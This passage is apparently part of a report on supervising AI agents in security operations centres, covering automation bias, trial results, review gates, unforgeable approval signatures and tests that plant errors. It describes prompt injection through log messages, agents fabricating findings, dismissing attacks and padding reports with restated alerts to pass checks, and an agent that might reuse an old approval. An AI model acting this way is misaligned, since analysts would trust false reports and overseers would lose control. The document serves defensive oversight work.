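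A screenshot shows that a service returned a result, but not that the result is relevant to the case. For example, the malware hash that the agent wrongly tied to a Windows computer had a genuine VirusTotal page.

### What analysts kept from the drafts

Analysts kept the agent's evidence more often than its conclusions:

| Part of the draft | Tickets where analysts kept it | Share of 108 |
|---|---|---|
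| Some or all of the text | 98 | 91% |
| Verdict | 72 | 67% |
| Recommended action | 74 | 69% |

The analysts were clearly selective. On seven tickets, the agent drafted a verdict of malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. One of these was the malware-hash error. Five others depended on how much an address's clean reputation should count against a rule match, and in four of those the firewall had already dropped the traffic.

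Analysts lowered 34 of the agent's verdicts and raised two, as calculated from the published counts. All 38 tickets that the agent called benign ended as benign. The agent may have been right every time, or analysts may have seen little reason to look further once a ticket was called benign.

As with the uncertain drafts, the data aren't enough to decide this, because nobody reinvestigated the tickets. Use was also voluntary, and analysts may have kept unusual tickets away from the agent. They questioned it in a follow-up message on only 17 tickets, but they could also check its work by reading the raw tool output on screen.

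The agent changed during the study, so the effect of the screenshots is hard to isolate. Only three tickets predate the screenshots. The researchers later added a new report layout, and analysts wrote their own instructions for the agent. With those instructions, the typical final report matched 98 percent of the draft's text, compared with 70 percent under the original instructions. A draft in an analyst's preferred layout needs less editing, whether or not its facts are right.

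The three main users believed that the agent saved them time, and the researchers estimated the saving at 30 to 50 percent. One user closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes with the agent, compared with an estimated 15 by hand. Another took 20.6 minutes, compared with estimates of 8 for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. The manual times are the analysts' own guesses.

These reviewers were probably more careful than most. Managers gave access only to experienced analysts, and the SOC had not officially approved the tool, so analysts used it at their own risk. Even so, one analyst said near the end, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

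### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Liu and Gao distinguish two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by disconnecting WS-114 because the agent's report names it. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem the system didn't flag, such as the missing logs from FS-03.

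Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work or if they viewed AI favorably. A SOC can't do much about reviewers' attitudes, but it can make findings easier to check, for instance with a link that opens the cited log entry.

People also reject AI advice that is correct. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with members of the general public, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. An analyst who rejects a correct warning leaves an intruder in place, so general distrust of the agent doesn't protect the network. The experiment tested only errors of commission, so it didn't measure how often people miss what an AI leaves out.

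### Trials with security analysts

Analysts generally do better with an agent than without one. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports that analysts finished simulated investigations 45 to 61 percent faster and 22 to 29 percent more accurately with an agent from Dropzone AI. These overall results don't separate the cases where the agent was right from those where it was wrong.

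In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) of Microsoft tested the company's agent for sorting emails that employees report as suspicious. The trial randomly assigned 167 outside analysts to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails. One group worked without the agent. Another saw the agent's verdict on each email and a short reason for it. The third worked through the emails in the agent's order, with no mention of AI.

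The agent had judged all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono planted errors. Each set of 25 included a malicious email that the agent appeared to call harmless, with a reason borrowed from a similar harmless email. It also included a harmless email that the agent appeared to call malicious. The table shows how often analysts gave the wrong answer:

| Email | Agent's verdict | Errors with the agent | Errors without it |
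|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 14% | 35% |
| Malicious | Harmless | 46% | 17% |

Only the differences in the last two rows are statistically clear. Analysts raised far fewer false alarms when the agent correctly called an email harmless, but when it wrongly called one harmless, they missed the attack 2.7 times as often as analysts working alone. The agent's false alarms had no clear effect, which resembles what Liu and Gao found when models read false notes from a tool.

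Bono's main results are much more favorable. With the agent, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.53 to 0.93. These figures assume that the agent closes every email it classifies as harmless and that analysts see only the rest, as in the actual product. About 83 percent of the gain in speed came from this shorter queue.

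The figures also assume that the agent makes no mistakes, and the collection contained only 11 malicious emails. Getting all 11 right is compatible with missing up to about 24 percent of malicious emails in general. Bono calculated results for an agent with 80 percent precision and recall, which is close to Microsoft's internal measurements. The F1 of analysts using the agent then falls to 0.77, still well above that of analysts working alone. Their recall is 0.70, compared with 0.79 without the agent. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial is too small to rule out a real loss.

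Bono concludes that analysts shouldn't spend time on emails the agent calls harmless, since they mostly agree with it anyway. But they still caught 54 percent of the planted attacks. Suppose an agent calls 1,000 emails harmless and 50 of them are malicious, the error rate that Bono told participants to expect. Applying the trial's error rates gives:

| Procedure | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
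| The agent closes all 1,000 | 50 | 0 |
| Analysts review them and see the verdict | 23 | 133 |
| Analysts review them without the agent | 8 or 9 | about 330 |

Showing the verdict avoids about 200 false alarms but leads to 14 or 15 more missed attacks, so it is worthwhile only if a missed attack does less harm than about 14 false alarms. That may be true of crude spam with a bad link, but not of the earlier cost example, where a missed intrusion was as harmful as 2,000 needless escalations.

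### Presenting the evidence before the verdict

A SOC can reduce the influence of an agent's wrong verdict by hiding it from the analyst at first. Liu and Gao cite research in which people relied less on an AI's advice when they had to decide before seeing it. For a dismissal that matters, the review screen could show the alert and the log entries, and reveal the agent's verdict only after the analyst enters one. This takes longer, and according to Bono's figures, analysts who don't see a verdict raise more false alarms, so a SOC would do it only for selected alerts.

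The form of the explanation also matters. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, had 24 people sort simulated alerts with four kinds of explanation. Half the participants were working analysts and half were graduate students with a security background.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
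| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence, with the reason on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

Participants decided fastest when given a written reason, but novices sometimes accepted the reason uncritically. Explanations of what would change the verdict took the most effort and led people to examine the alert more closely. For claim 2, such an explanation could be "If the lease began after 02:14:07, this is the wrong workstation", so the reviewer would know to look up when the lease began. The study is small, its author works for a security vendor, and participants took about 20 seconds per decision, far less time than an investigation takes. Its ranking of the four designs is a reasonable starting point for a SOC's own test.

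### What practitioners worry about

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost et al., 2026) reports interviews with 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organizations. When shown five risks of language models, they rated over-reliance highest in almost all interviews, above hallucination. Their older complaint about security tools was false alarms, but with language models they worried more that an analyst would believe the model when it wrongly called an attack harmless.

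One SOC manager expected review to disappear gradually. The tool works well, so an analyst skips a check, "and then they skip it again and again", until the model is making decisions that nobody assigned to it. A few practitioners admitted that they didn't always verify a model's output. They blamed time pressure, fatigue and growing trust, and one warned that a model's output can be persuasive even when it's wrong.

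These are opinions, and the interviewers themselves had listed over-reliance as a risk. But the manager's account fits the trial results, and it suggests that a SOC shouldn't depend on each analyst choosing to be careful when the harness can require the check.

Practitioners disagreed about automatic action. One analyst considered it too risky. Another thought delay was more dangerous, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Each position makes sense for some accounts. Locking a student out overnight does little harm, but locking a service account may stop a hospital's backups.

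### Five decisions and their review gates

A review gate stops work until a named person approves. A SOC can decide where to put gates by asking how much harm a wrong decision would do and how hard it would be to undo. The table lists decisions from easiest to hardest to undo.

| Decision | If it is wrong | Who approves | What they open or rerun | What blocks approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a machine | Work stops until someone reconnects it | Analyst on duty; for a server, also its owner | The hostile log entry; the address lease at that time | An unchecked identity claim |
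| Disable an account | A person or program loses access | Analyst on duty; for a service account, also its owner | The account's recent logons; the programs that use it | Unknown dependencies, or evidence about the machine only |
| Dismiss an alert | An attack continues unseen | An analyst, or the harness for alert types the SOC has tested | A record of harmless activity; entry counts for each source | No records, a failed query or a gap in the logs |
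| Close an incident | An intruder stays while the logs expire | Incident lead and an analyst from outside the case | Important counts; searches of all other machines | A server without logs, or an open question about scope |
| Report to a regulator or court | Others act on a false statement | Incident lead and a lawyer; for a court, also the examiner who will testify | Every cited entry in raw form, with its hash | A changed entry, or an inference worded as a fact |

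Human approval matters more for dismissing an alert than for isolating a computer, even though reopening an alert takes one click. An employee whose computer loses its connection calls the help desk within minutes, so the SOC soon hears about a wrong isolation, but nobody complains about a wrongly dismissed alert. Tsegai and colleagues recommend human review for high-impact decisions, and dismissing an alert often has more impact than it seems to.

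In the invented case, the first gate would prevent the agent from isolating the wrong machine. The agent asks to isolate WS-114, but the analyst checks the lease for 02:14:07, finds WS-131, and isolates that machine instead.

Disabling the service account needs more thought, because a nightly backup may depend on it. One manager in the study by Thurner and colleagues had a model that kept flagging the organization's own nightly backups as data theft. The account's owner can tell the analyst which jobs would stop, and may prefer to change the password and restrict the account to the servers that need it.

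If the agent then finds an archive created at 02:31 on every earlier night and proposes to dismiss the alert, the gate should block the dismissal. A scheduled job explains the archive, but not the 61 failed logons or a logon from an employee's workstation. Before approving a dismissal, the reviewer needs a harmless explanation for each suspicious event in the alert, supported by a log entry.

The incident can't close until someone determines whether the intruder reached FS-03, by examining that server's disk or DC-01's ticket records. If those are gone as well, the incident lead can close the case but has to record under their own name that the organization accepts the uncertainty.

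A report to a regulator may have to go out before that, because breach-reporting laws often set deadlines of a few days. Reviewers should therefore be able to approve an incomplete report, but not an overconfident one. If someone has checked both clocks, the organization could state that 1.8 GB left for an outside address after the archive was created. It would add that it hasn't yet determined what the data contained or how the intruder got in. Reviewers should not approve a report that says "The intruder entered through a phishing email."

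### When two people approve

Practitioners in the interviews already require two people to approve a new response procedure. A second approver helps most if they decide independently. Suppose each reviewer has a 46 percent chance of missing a wrong "harmless" verdict, as in Bono's trial. If their errors are independent, both miss it about 21 percent of the time (0.46 × 0.46). If the second reviewer trusts the first's decision without checking, the rate stays at 46 percent.

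Real reviewers are only partly independent, since they see the same evidence and share the same training. A SOC can make them more independent by hiding the first reviewer's decision from the second, or by giving them different tasks. For a closure, the incident lead could check the main sequence of events while the outside analyst checks only log coverage and the search for other affected machines.

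### Approvals that the agent cannot issue

A gate is useless if the agent can mark its own finding as approved. AIIR, the earlier version of the forensic system Valhuntir, prevents this with a password that only the human examiner knows:

1. The agent saves each finding as a draft. None of its tools can approve one.
2. The examiner reviews the finding and enters the password, either directly at the terminal or in a browser page.
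3. The program turns the password into a secret key with PBKDF2, a function that repeats a calculation 600,000 times to slow down anyone guessing passwords.
4. It computes a signature from the key and the finding's text.
5. It stores the signature in a ledger outside the case folder and outside the agent's reach.

The calculation is

key = PBKDF2(password)

signature = HMAC-SHA256(key, observation + interpretation)

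HMAC is a hash that also depends on a secret key. Without the key, the agent can't produce a valid signature. If someone edits "WS-131" to "WS-114" in an approved finding, the signature no longer matches the text.

Before producing a report, the program compares the approved findings with the ledger. It flags a finding without a signature, a signature without a finding, and text that changed after signing. AppliedIR's *User Guide*, which covers the current version, adds that only approved findings enter the report. In the earlier version, the flags appear as alerts inside the finished report. If a report will leave the organization, a SOC should make any flag block it.

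A signature shows that someone with the password approved a particular text, but not that the person read it. On the review page AppliedIR describes, an examiner can step through findings with one key, approve each with another, and enter the password once for the whole batch. This is convenient for a careful examiner but also lets a tired one sign 30 findings in a minute. The harness could keep the approve button inactive until the reviewer has opened the cited entries and rerun the required queries. A reviewer could still click through without reading, but skipping the evidence would take deliberate effort. Rajhans similarly recommends recording which explanations an analyst viewed before approving.

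If a SOC approves actions as well as findings, its signature should cover, in addition to the text, the action, the target, the hashes of the cited entries and an expiry time. Otherwise the agent could take an approval given today for isolating WS-131 and use it next month to isolate a different machine. The program that carries out the action has to check the signature, and the agent must not hold credentials that let it isolate machines directly.

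HMAC has a drawback for courts because an outside expert can't verify a signature without the examiner's help, since checking it requires the same password-derived key used to create it. A public-key signature avoids this because the examiner signs with a private key and anyone can check the result with the matching public key.

AIIR also relies on human approval as its main defense against instructions that an intruder plants in a file name or log message to steer the model. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary won't see those instructions, which is another reason to make the approval gate open the raw entry.

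### How many reviews a SOC can handle

AIDA, the agent with separate model calls for challenge and judgment, escalated 18.4 percent of its test alerts, or 184 in 1,000. At ten minutes each, those reviews take

184 × 10 ÷ 60 = 30.7 hours,

or about four eight-hour shifts. Reviewing all 1,000 alerts would take 167 hours.

By the rough time estimates given earlier, ten minutes is enough for the five quickest types of check, but not for checking a claim about the cause, let alone one like "the intruder touched no other server". If the SOC has only 15 hours for reviews, each one gets less than five minutes, and reviewers will probably skip the check on the order of events. A SOC that plans for ten-minute reviews should set aside separate time for closing incidents.

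The figure of 184 also depends on the share of alerts that came from an attack, which was 18 percent in the test. AIDA wrongly escalated 12 of the test's 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2 percent. If only one alert in 1,000 came from an attack and AIDA's error rates stayed the same, it would escalate about 13 alerts in 1,000, which would take just over two hours to review. A SOC with 20,000 alerts a day would need about 42 hours of review a day, compared with more than 600 at the test's rate. But only one escalation in 13 would be a real attack, so reviewers may start to expect false alarms.

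Reviewing even a 5 percent sample of the 987 dismissed alerts would mean 49 reviews and take about eight hours, four times as long as reviewing the escalations. A SOC can start with the dismissals that have the weakest support, such as those where only one search returned any records, and add a smaller random sample from the rest. It can save time on escalations by grouping related alerts, since a single scan of a web server can trigger hundreds of alerts that a reviewer can decide on together.

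### More autonomy or more review

One argument for giving the agent more autonomy is that people working alone make many mistakes. In Bono's trial, analysts without the agent missed about a fifth of the malicious emails, and only 42 percent of the emails they flagged were malicious. Large companies also can't review every alert by hand. One security chief in the interviews, whose company has more than 150,000 employees, had already automated part of the triage for accounts that log in from distant places too quickly for one person to have traveled between them. Waiting for approval also gives an intruder time to copy files or move to another server.

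The strongest evidence for more review is that analysts let through 46 percent of wrong "harmless" verdicts and that models dismiss some alerts by themselves. In Canale's simulated network, models removed 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks from the analysts' queue. Analysts who stop investigating by hand may also become worse at spotting the agent's mistakes, though nobody seems to have measured this in a SOC. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to find tumors without AI was about 6 percent lower after a few months of working with it.

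The arguments for acting quickly and for requiring human review are both sound, but they mostly apply to different decisions. Speed matters most for isolating machines, which is easy to undo. The risk of wrongly ruling out an intrusion matters most for dismissals and closures, where a few minutes of extra review rarely do harm. A SOC can therefore let the agent isolate some machines without prior approval and still require evidence and human approval for most dismissals.

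To decide which machines, let *p* be the chance that a machine is compromised, *D* the harm an intruder would do while the agent waits for approval, and *W* the cost of isolating a healthy machine until someone reconnects it. Acting first makes sense if

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *W*.

Suppose *p* is 80 percent and a half-hour wait would do harm equal to ten lost hours of work. If wrongly isolating an employee's workstation wastes two hours, the expected loss is 8 hours from waiting and 0.4 hours from acting, so the agent should act. If isolating a file server stops 200 people from working for half an hour, *W* is 100 hours and the expected loss from acting is 20 hours, so the agent should wait. The SOC has to take *p* from its own record of checked findings, not from the agent's stated confidence.

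Automatic isolation still has to pass the checks a program can run, such as the lease check that catches claim 2. The harness should also cap how many machines the agent can isolate in an hour, so one bad query can't disconnect a whole department. If nobody reviews an isolation within 30 minutes, the harness should call the incident lead and keep the machine offline, since reconnecting it automatically could let an intruder back in.

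## Testing whether the checks catch errors

A wrong report reaches its readers only if the agent makes an error and the review misses it. If *e* is the share of reports with an error, and *d* is the share of those errors that the checks catch, the share of reports that go out wrong is

*e* × (1 − *d*).

If an agent makes errors in 20 percent of its reports and the checks catch 75 percent of them, 5 percent of reports go out with errors. The same share goes out with errors if the agent makes them in 10 percent of its reports and the checks catch half. A SOC can't tell these cases apart by counting the mistakes that surface later, so it has to measure *d*, the share of errors the checks catch, separately.

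### Planting errors in finished reports

The most direct way to measure *d* is to put known errors into copies of real reports. A test coordinator copies reports that an analyst has already verified, changes one claim in each copy, and sends the copies through the normal review. The coordinator keeps a private list of the changes and withdraws each copy before anyone acts on it.

| Claim type | Planted error | What should catch it |
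|---|---|---|
| A record exists | Cite an identifier that the SIEM doesn't hold | Automatic lookup |
| A field has a value | Change 10.4.7.114 to 10.4.7.141 throughout the report | Automatic comparison |
| A count | Cut two minutes off the query's time range and report the lower number | A person who reads the query |
| An identity | Cite a real lease of the address from the next day | The lease rule |
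| An order of events | Give the time a connection closed as its start | A person who compares the times |
| A cause | Attribute the archive to another session of the same account | Comparison of session identifiers |
| An absence | Delete the note that one server sent no logs | Entry counts for each server |
| An origin | Cite a real phishing email that an unrelated employee received | A person who opens the email |

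A planted error has to be consistent with the rest of the report. If the coordinator changes only one of five mentions of an address, a reviewer will notice the mismatch without opening a log entry, and the test will overstate what the checks catch. Mistakes from past cases make good templates, such as the subdomain that the university's agent invented to match a tunnel alert.

For each planted error, the coordinator records which program or person caught it first, then runs the remaining checks to see whether they catch it too. If only one analyst catches a certain kind of error, it will get through when that analyst is away. The test also needs unaltered reports, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

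Programs can process hundreds of planted errors in minutes. *Dataset Documentation* describes how one forensic agent's tests use tiny synthetic inputs to check the rules that block exaggerated claims. One test confirms that the agent can report finding nothing malicious only after its tools have processed the evidence. The project measures accuracy on real evidence separately, since a rule can work as written and still not cover the mistakes an agent makes.

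Reviewers are harder to test because they read more carefully when they know a test is under way. Managers can tell them that planted errors appear throughout the year, without saying when. Even then, the test covers only the kinds of error the coordinator thought of.

### How much 15 out of 20 shows

Suppose the checks catch 15 of 20 planted errors, or 75 percent. The sample is small, so the true rate could be quite different. A standard formula, the Wilson score interval, gives a 95 percent range of

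(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *p* = 0.75, *n* = 20 and *z* = 1.96, the range is about 53 to 89 percent, so the checks might catch just over half of such errors or nearly nine in ten. Catching 75 of 100 errors would narrow the range to 66 to 82 percent.

The total can also hide large differences between types of claim. The 20 errors might break down like this:

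| Claim type | Caught | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Field values | 5 of 5 | 57–100% |
| Identities | 5 of 5 | 57–100% |
| Causes | 3 of 5 | 23–88% |
| Absences | 2 of 5 | 12–77% |

The 75 percent applies only if the agent's real errors are spread evenly over these four types. If half of them concern absences, 30 percent causes, and 10 percent each of the other two, the expected catch rate is

0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.58.

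Separating the results by error type also helps the SOC decide what to fix. If reviewers miss errors about absence, the review screen should show entry counts. If they miss errors about cause, they may need more time. Five errors of each type are too few to guide these decisions, but the SOC can combine several months of results if the procedure stays the same.

### Reinvestigating closed alerts without the first verdict

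Planted errors test how well people review reports, but most dismissed alerts are never reviewed. To estimate how many of these were attacks, the SOC can have a person investigate a random sample of them from scratch, without seeing the agent's report or verdict. Hiding the verdict matters because analysts in Bono's trial missed far more attacks when the agent had called them harmless.

A reviewer who knows that the agent closed every alert in the sample can guess the verdict anyway, so the coordinator should mix in some escalated alerts and known attacks. The SOC also has to draw the sample before the logs expire.

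Suppose the reviewers find no attacks among 300 closed alerts. If *m* is the share of all closed alerts that were attacks, the chance of this result is

(1 − *m*)³⁰⁰.

If the miss rate *m* is 0.99 percent, the chance of finding no missed attacks in 300 alerts is 5 percent. A SOC that finds none can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below about 1 percent. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same limit. One missed attack in the sample would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent. Reviewing 300 alerts would take 65 hours at 13 minutes each, the average for manual work in the first trial by Banstola and colleagues.

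A miss rate below 1 percent has to be compared with how rare attacks are. If one alert in 1,000 is an attack, an agent that closed every alert unread would pass this test about 74 percent of the time. In a SOC with 20,000 alerts a day, a 1 percent miss rate would allow 200 missed attacks a day, ten times as many as occur. A clean sample can rule out a very bad failure, but it can't show what share of attacks the agent catches. To measure that share, the SOC needs staged attacks, in which its staff safely imitate an intruder on the network and count how many of the resulting alerts the agent closed.

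Reviewers also make mistakes, and the known attacks in the sample show how often. If reviewers recognize only 83 percent of them, as analysts working alone did in Bono's trial, the limit of 1 percent rises to 1.2 percent. A reviewer's disagreement with the agent also doesn't prove that the agent was wrong. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) reports that two security engineers at Amazon Web Services gave the same verdict on test cases 94.2 percent of the time. A third person should therefore settle each disagreement from the log entries, though all three will miss an attack that the logs never recorded.

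### Reports that only restate the alert

An agent can pass every citation check without investigating anything. If the alert shows that a service account logged in to FS-02 at 02:14:07, the agent can repeat this, cite the logon entry and recommend escalation. Every claim in its report would be true and supported. Begimher and colleagues call this alert parroting. *From Alert to Evidence* (Blackard, 2026), a SANS paper on AI agents for forensic triage, similarly distinguishes tools that summarize alerts from investigations, which usually require more than a static summary.

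A SOC can test whether its checks catch parroting by planting a report that only paraphrases the alert, with every citation correct. A procedure that scores only the share of supported claims will give this report 100 percent.

SIR-Bench gives separate credit for novel findings. A finding is novel only if the alert didn't contain it, it is independent evidence for or against an attack, and the agent had to query a tool to discover it. The benchmark's 794 cases (475 attacks and 319 harmless cases) came from replaying 129 patterns from past incidents in test cloud accounts and using a model to create variations. Engineers listed the findings that a thorough investigation of each case should reach.

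The team's own agent recognized 97.1 percent of the attacks and reported an average of 5.67 novel findings per attack. Its results differed widely by type:

| Attack type | Attacks recognized | Harmless cases dismissed | Expected novel findings reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access | 97.3% | 76.8% | 41.9% |
| Brute force | 99.3% | 61.0% | 35.7% |
| Misconfiguration | 94.0% | 82.7% | 25.2% |
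| Malicious file execution | 96.3% | 47.8% | 18.0% |

The paper also reports 41.9 percent as the overall share of novel findings, but that is the figure for the best category. Weighting the four rows by their number of attacks gives about 34 percent. The rows imply about 100 false alarms, but the paper reports 85.

For malicious files, the agent recognized nearly all the attacks but reported less than a fifth of the expected evidence. It could search only CloudTrail, Amazon's log of actions in a cloud account, which doesn't record the programs that run on a machine. It also called 52 percent of the harmless cases attacks, so its high recognition rate came partly from calling so many cases attacks. At these rates, an "attack" verdict from the agent raises the odds of a real attack by less than a factor of two.

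SIR-Bench's grading method can accept a wrong finding as correct, a weakness that a SOC should avoid in its own tests. The method compares findings using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, and counts a score above 0.42 as a match. Suppose the answer key contains "At 02:14:07 the address 10.4.7.114 belonged to WS-131" and the agent names WS-114 instead. Seven of the eight words match, so the finding scores about 0.88 and gets full credit. The method agreed with human graders 91.3 percent of the time, but a SOC can easily add an exact comparison of names, numbers and times to catch such errors. It should also count false findings, which don't lower the coverage score.

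### The Find Evil! contest

The SANS Institute describes Find Evil!, the contest Mulder won, as the largest evaluation of autonomous incident response agents by practitioners so far. The contest grew out of Protocol SIFT, a prototype that connects a model to SANS's free forensic workstation. Rob T. Lee of SANS demonstrated the prototype at the RSA security conference in 2026, where it analyzed a computer's system drive in 14 minutes and 27 seconds.

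In its launch announcement, SANS Institute (2026) admitted that Protocol SIFT hallucinated more than the team would like. It also warns that the prototype has not been formally validated for forensic cases. Competition entrants had from April 15 to June 15 to build something more reliable on top of it, and their agents had to correct their own errors without human help.

The contest drew 4,413 registrations and 291 submissions, of which 123 submissions qualified for judging. SANS calls these finalists. Ninety practicing incident responders completed 1,775 evaluations, about 14 per finalist. No rubric existed for grading an autonomous investigation (SANS Institute, 2026), and several judges wrote their own harnesses to check the entrants' harnesses.

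The judging had three rounds:

1. Judges ran the agents on real case data and scored the results. Documentation alone earned no credit.
2. Judges attacked the safeguards. They tried to make agents alter the evidence, reach files outside the permitted folders, and run commands hidden in their input.
3. Judges reran the finalists on evidence that the teams had never seen and traced findings back to the raw artifacts. Claims that they couldn't reproduce did not count.

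The last round is the most useful one for a SOC to copy, because builders can adjust an agent to tests they know. Protocol SIFT++, which came fifth, had a perfect score on a practice case, but the model may have seen that case's public answer key in training. Prior exposure to the answers is a less likely explanation for a reproducible result on new evidence.

One judge, Luke Pearson, ran Mulder on a test disk image, and it identified 119 of the 143 artifacts of compromise, or 83 percent. Tracing those 119 to their sources would not reveal the other 24. Pearson's published comment doesn't include the number of false findings. The result is also weak evidence of how much Mulder would miss on another computer, because it comes from a single image, on which one overlooked program may account for several of the missing artifacts.

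### What the gates rule out

The SANS Institute wrote in its announcement of the winners that judges could compare how thorough the agents were "with fabrication effectively ruled out". On its results page, it calls this a "solved-problem milestone for the field".

The statement in the announcement comes right after a report that almost all of the 123 entries blocked attempts to alter the systems under investigation. Read-only access protects the evidence, but an agent with read-only access can still invent a subdomain in its report. The relevant safeguard here is a gate that rejects any finding that doesn't lead to a real artifact. The results page describes this gate and reports that nearly every serious entry had both the gate and read-only access.

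A working gate of this kind confirms that the cited artifact exists, but an agent can misread a real artifact, as in claim 2. The gate could also pass claim 7 if it cited a search that ran correctly and found nothing. Some gates check only the citation, so the text of a finding may still contain an invented detail. A gate also can't detect findings the agent missed, because the agent never submits them.

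A gate also accepts log entries that really are in the log but were written by an intruder. Wilson warns in *The Weight of Evidence* that agents can't reliably tell evidence from instructions. A SOC's tests should therefore include log messages that tell the agent to close the alert.

Readers can't put a number on "effectively ruled out" without knowing how many findings the judges traced. If the judges had traced 300 findings chosen at random and found none fabricated, the fabrication rate would be below about 1 percent. Neither the announcement nor the results page gives the number of findings traced or the number of records misread. The contest does show that many teams could build citation gates into code instead of relying on instructions to the model. As SANS argues, this lets judges concentrate on how deeply an agent investigates.

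SANS Institute suggests that buyers ask vendors for a written account of misses and false positives, and ask whether an independent party can rerun the agent and get the same findings. In the contest, teams that documented their failures scored higher than teams that claimed perfect accuracy. A buyer should also ask for errors broken down by claim type, because an agent that reports file names accurately may still be wrong about claims like "the intruder touched no other server".

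### Retesting after a change

Test results apply only to the setup that produced them. Jajodia and colleagues say the rapid release of new models is one difficulty in evaluating them, and a new prompt or log format can affect results as much as a new model. The SOC should therefore save the exact model version, the prompt, the query templates, the checking rules and the list of log sources with every report and test result. The SANS practitioner writing in The Hacker News testified about one case two years after the investigation, by which time the available technology had advanced well. Opposing lawyers can exploit that gap if nobody recorded what the tools could do at the time of the investigation.

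Retesting requires a fixed set of cases with exported logs and a verified answer for each, because live logs change and expire. *SecRespond*, a benchmark for investigating machines after a successful attack, uses frozen disk snapshots. A SOC should keep some of its cases hidden from the people who write the prompts, so they can't tune the agent to those cases.

What to rerun depends on the change:

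| Change | Rerun | Look for |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The agent on every fixed case, three times | New errors in each claim type; a shift in stated confidence |
| Prompt or report layout | The same cases, plus planted errors with human reviewers | Missing caveats; citations that reviewers stop opening |
| Log source or parser | Searches for known events, query templates, citation checks | Empty results; renamed fields; identifiers that no longer work |
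| Checking rule | All stored planted errors and sound reports | Errors that now get through; true claims that the rule now rejects |

For a new model or prompt, the SOC can then proceed in five steps:

1. Run the old and new versions on the same cases, and have someone grade the results without knowing which version produced them. Elastic also judges results blind in its benchmark for security agents, which examines the parameters a model passes to each tool as well.
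2. Count the cases where the two versions differ. Suppose the new version corrects 12 cases out of 200 and breaks three. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3.5 percent of the time, so the new one is probably better overall. But if all three new errors are false claims that an intruder touched no other server, the SOC shouldn't let it close incidents yet.
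3. Run the new version alongside the old one on live alerts for two weeks, without permission to close any. A person investigates a sample of the alerts on which they disagree, plus a smaller random sample of the rest, since both versions may make the same mistake.
4. Give the new version permission to close alerts one alert type at a time, and start a new sample of 300 closed alerts. A clean sample from the old version doesn't count toward it.
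5. Keep the old version ready in case the new one does worse than expected, and repeat the fixed cases every month even if nothing seems to have changed. A supplier may have altered a log format or updated a hosted model without telling the SOC.
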